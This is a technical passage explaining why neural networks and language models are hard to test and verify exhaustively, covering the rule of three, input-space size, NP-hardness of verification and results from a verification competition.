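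Often a tester cares only about failures and hasn't seen any. If the network fails with probability p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

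If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/1,000, or about 0.3 per cent. This is how the figure for Fawzi and colleagues' 1,000 pairs of images was calculated. Greater confidence requires a larger numerator, such as 6.9 for 99.9 per cent. If one of n tests fails, the 95 per cent limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule shows that plain sampling can establish little about rare events in language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used plain sampling to collect 10,000 replies per prompt. If none were harmful, the upper limit on the harmful rate for that prompt would be 0.03 per cent, or 300 in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean replies, so researchers use sampling methods that target rare outputs.

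The tests must also be independent. Nikolaou and colleagues made 5 billion comparisons without finding a collision, but they used only 100,000 prompts. Each prompt was used in many comparisons, so dividing 3 by 5 billion would overstate the evidence. Splitting the prompts into 50,000 separate pairs avoids this overlap. If the prompts are a random sample, dividing 3 by 50,000 gives an upper limit of 0.006 per cent on the chance that two such prompts collide, although a more careful calculation could lower that limit. If a tester writes 1,000 prompts and rewords each one ten times, and the reworded versions always succeed or fail together, the 10,000 tests provide no more evidence than 1,000 would.

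### The distribution behind the numbers

Both the Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a language model passes 10,000 random prompts, of which 100 are in Welsh. The upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.03 per cent, but for Welsh prompts alone it is about 3 per cent. If the developer then launches a service in Wales where most prompts are in Welsh, only the second limit is relevant.

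An attacker changes the distribution even more by choosing inputs that cause failures. Random simulation of the collision-avoidance networks had the same weakness. Running 1.5 million encounters without a collision limits the collision rate to one in 500,000, but only for encounters whose starting conditions are evenly spread.

A tester who doesn't know which inputs will be common in use can combine the rule of three with a feature map to calculate a limit on the failure rate in each cell. If each of 100 cells passes 3,000 random tests, 300,000 in all, the limit for each cell is 0.1 per cent. But each limit has a 5 per cent risk of being wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all 100 at once, the tester needs to replace the 3 in the rule with 7.6, which raises the total to 760,000 tests. The limits then hold however the mix of cells changes, as long as the inputs within each cell stay similar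 to the ones tested, but a cell with no tests has no limit.

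## Why can the inputs of a large model not all be mapped?

A feature map is manageable because each cell stands for many inputs. Nobody can run all those inputs through a large model, and faster computers would barely help. Compilation and splitting avoid running the inputs one by one, but they can take exponential time. A finished table would also be too long to read.

### What a million runs a second can cover

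Suppose a computer runs a network a million times a second. One processor core ran the small aircraft networks at about that speed, but a large language model runs far more slowly.

| Input space | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 binary inputs | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 binary inputs | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |
| GPT-2 prompts of two tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| GPT-2 prompts of three tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 years |
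| GPT-2 prompts of four tokens | 6.4 × 10^18 | 202,000 years |

A million such computers working together would finish the four-token prompts in about 74 days, but five-token prompts would take them 10,000 years. GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Storage is also a limit. Recording only the top-ranked token takes two bytes per prompt, but the table for four-token prompts would take up about 13 million terabytes.

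*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and observe its outputs must, in the worst case, try every input, because any input it skips could be the only one that breaks the property being checked. The paper concludes that practical proofs need a set of inputs that follows a rule, such as a fixed pattern of permitted text, instead of every sequence up to some length.

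### Covering the gaps between grid points

With continuous inputs, one run can cover infinitely many neighbouring points if there is a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and moving each input by at most some amount changes a score by at most twice that amount. If the score at one point is 0.1 above the danger level, it can't fall below that level unless some input moves by more than 0.05. Ten values per input (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) then cover the whole space, provided the score has this margin at every grid point.

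With d inputs, the grid has 10^d points. Five inputs need 100,000 runs, which take a tenth of a second at the speed above. Ten inputs take 2.8 hours and 20 take 3.2 million years. If the margin is half as large, the grid needs 2^d times as many points.

Developers can train a network so that its output changes more slowly as the input changes, which allows a coarser grid. But even with only two values per pixel, the grid for a 784-pixel image would have about 10^236 points. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that limiting how fast the whole model's output can change works poorly for transformers. The limit weakens the selective attention that makes them capable, and the neighbourhoods it certifies are still very small.

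### Why finding one violation can be hard

A verifier that uses the weights doesn't have to run every input. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check, and here checking a proposed violation takes one run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

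The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)". Its first part fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. Among all combinations of 0s and 1s, that is also the only one for which ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 instead of 0. The second part works in the same way with A and C swapped. The network

y = 1 − ReLU(C − A − B) − ReLU(A − B − C)

therefore outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If a safety property forbids the output 1, finding a violation means finding a solution to the formula. Inputs between 0 and 1 could create false solutions, but a few extra units can exclude them. For any x from 0 to 1, for instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

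Anyone can solve this formula by hand, but no known method is fast for every formula with hundreds of variables.

Marzari and colleagues used the same translation to show that counting violations is *#P-complete*, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Their proof relies on each solution of the formula matching exactly one violating input, so the two counts are equal (both are six in the example). Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. A formula that is true whenever at least one of several alternatives holds is easy to satisfy, but counting its solutions exactly is #P-complete.

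Froese and colleagues proved that verification is hard for every region of inputs that has some volume, even for two-layer networks with one output, so choosing a convenient region doesn't remove the difficulty. Having few inputs makes some questions easier. Their method for deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective takes time proportional to (d + 1)^d for d inputs, multiplied by a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the layer. The first factor is 7,776 for five inputs and about 10^26 for 20.

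### Why counting regions is hard

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even with just one hidden layer. The difficulty comes from on-off patterns that no input can produce. For example, the units ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − z) and ReLU(x − z) have eight on-off patterns but only six regions, one for each order of x, y and z. The other two patterns would require a cycle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. In a larger network that compares only some pairs of inputs, counting the patterns without such a cycle is #P-complete.

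For networks with two or more hidden layers, no fast method can always estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor, unless common assumptions about computation are wrong. Just telling whether such a network has more than one region is NP-hard. With a single hidden layer, this is easy, because a program only has to check whether the units that switch at the same boundary cancel each other out.

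The count also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues compare six commonly used definitions, and one of their small examples has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on which is used.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

All these results concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, no method is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how current tools did on a wide range of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It uses straight-line limits like PREMAP's and splits the problem where those limits are too loose.

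The competition included 100 networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables each, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. It also solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit. When researchers first posed those problems, some took days and others never finished.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region checked | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within set limits | 12 of 12 |
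| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels of a photograph | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Slight changes to a photograph | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to a photograph | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many as the larger transformer. But the success rates aren't directly comparable, because the designers of the transformer problems removed the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The designers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so this set is a weak test of whether a tool reports false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

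The size of the region matters more for a map. In the transformer problems, each colour value can move one shade up or down, so a single proof covers up to 10^1466 images, far more than anyone could run through the network. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size, so the proof covers at most one part in 10^5932 of the input space. In the table, only the problems for the safety certificates, which are networks with at most six inputs, cover the whole space of interest.

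Proofs for small regions can also take a lot of computing time. The developer of one group of image classifiers, which were specially trained to make such proofs possible, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and those failures alone used about 35 days of computing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, which means their proofs are correct but they may fail to reach an answer.

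For language models, the proofs so far are much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked the smallest GPT-2's next token, but only for tiny changes to the embeddings of 50 sample texts. Raising a safety factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false certificates in its tests, but cut the share it could certify at a radius of 0.002 from 54 to 40 per cent. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behaviour at GPT-2's scale, closing quotation marks, but only on a specially constructed version of the model and for a declared set of prompts. It reports a counterexample outside that set.

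### A table nobody could read

The complete table for three-token prompts would have about 127 trillion rows, which is about a million times the number of weights in the smallest GPT-2. A person reading one row a second would need four million years to finish it.

Software could search the rows for anything easy to define, such as every prompt that leads to a particular word. Other properties, such as whether the continuation is harmful, would require a judgement on each row. A classifier that made one mistake per million rows would still mislabel about 127 million rows. Averaging the rows would make the table short enough to read but would hide rare exceptions.

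A search can also miss exceptions. VNN-COMP included SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted violations that standard gradient searches struggle to find. A deliberately simple tool using such a search found none of the violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviours that no efficient test will reveal.

### Are realistic inputs enough?

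Almost all possible images look like static and almost all token sequences are gibberish, so one could map only the realistic inputs. This works well when a few numbers are enough to describe them. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network uses images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. An image generator is placed in front of this controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the specified inputs, but they don't cover a real picture of a snowy taxiway if the generator can't draw snow.

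Nobody has a description of realistic text that is nearly as short. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10^20 prompts of 20 tokens, and running them all at a million per second would take 3.2 million years.

Another approach is to weight inputs by how likely they are. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried this on classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The verifier found counterexamples when a GPT-2 classifier was required to be right throughout a region of its internal representations. The paper then used a statistical model of where harmful prompts tend to lie, and certified correct answers for 90 per cent of the probability under that model with GPT-2, 80 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and 55 per cent with BERT. A more cautious threshold for calling a prompt harmful raised BERT's figure to 100 per cent and GPT-2's to 98, though it presumably also flagged more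 harmless prompts.

The weighted figures are more useful for predicting ordinary performance, because many points in the region may not correspond to any prompt. But their accuracy depends on how well the statistical model predicts which prompts the network will receive. An attacker can also look for prompts in the part of the region that has no certificate.

Other inputs can fall outside a realistic set. Some are unusual, like the Reddit usernames that GPT-3 couldn't repeat. Others come from faults, as when a broken camera sends static or a failed sensor reports an impossible speed. If a safety guarantee doesn't cover such inputs, something must keep them from reaching the network. Jia and Rinard's rounding layer does this for aircraft readings, because the network receives only points on the grid. An image generator used only during verification doesn't block such inputs once the controller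 is connected to a real camera.
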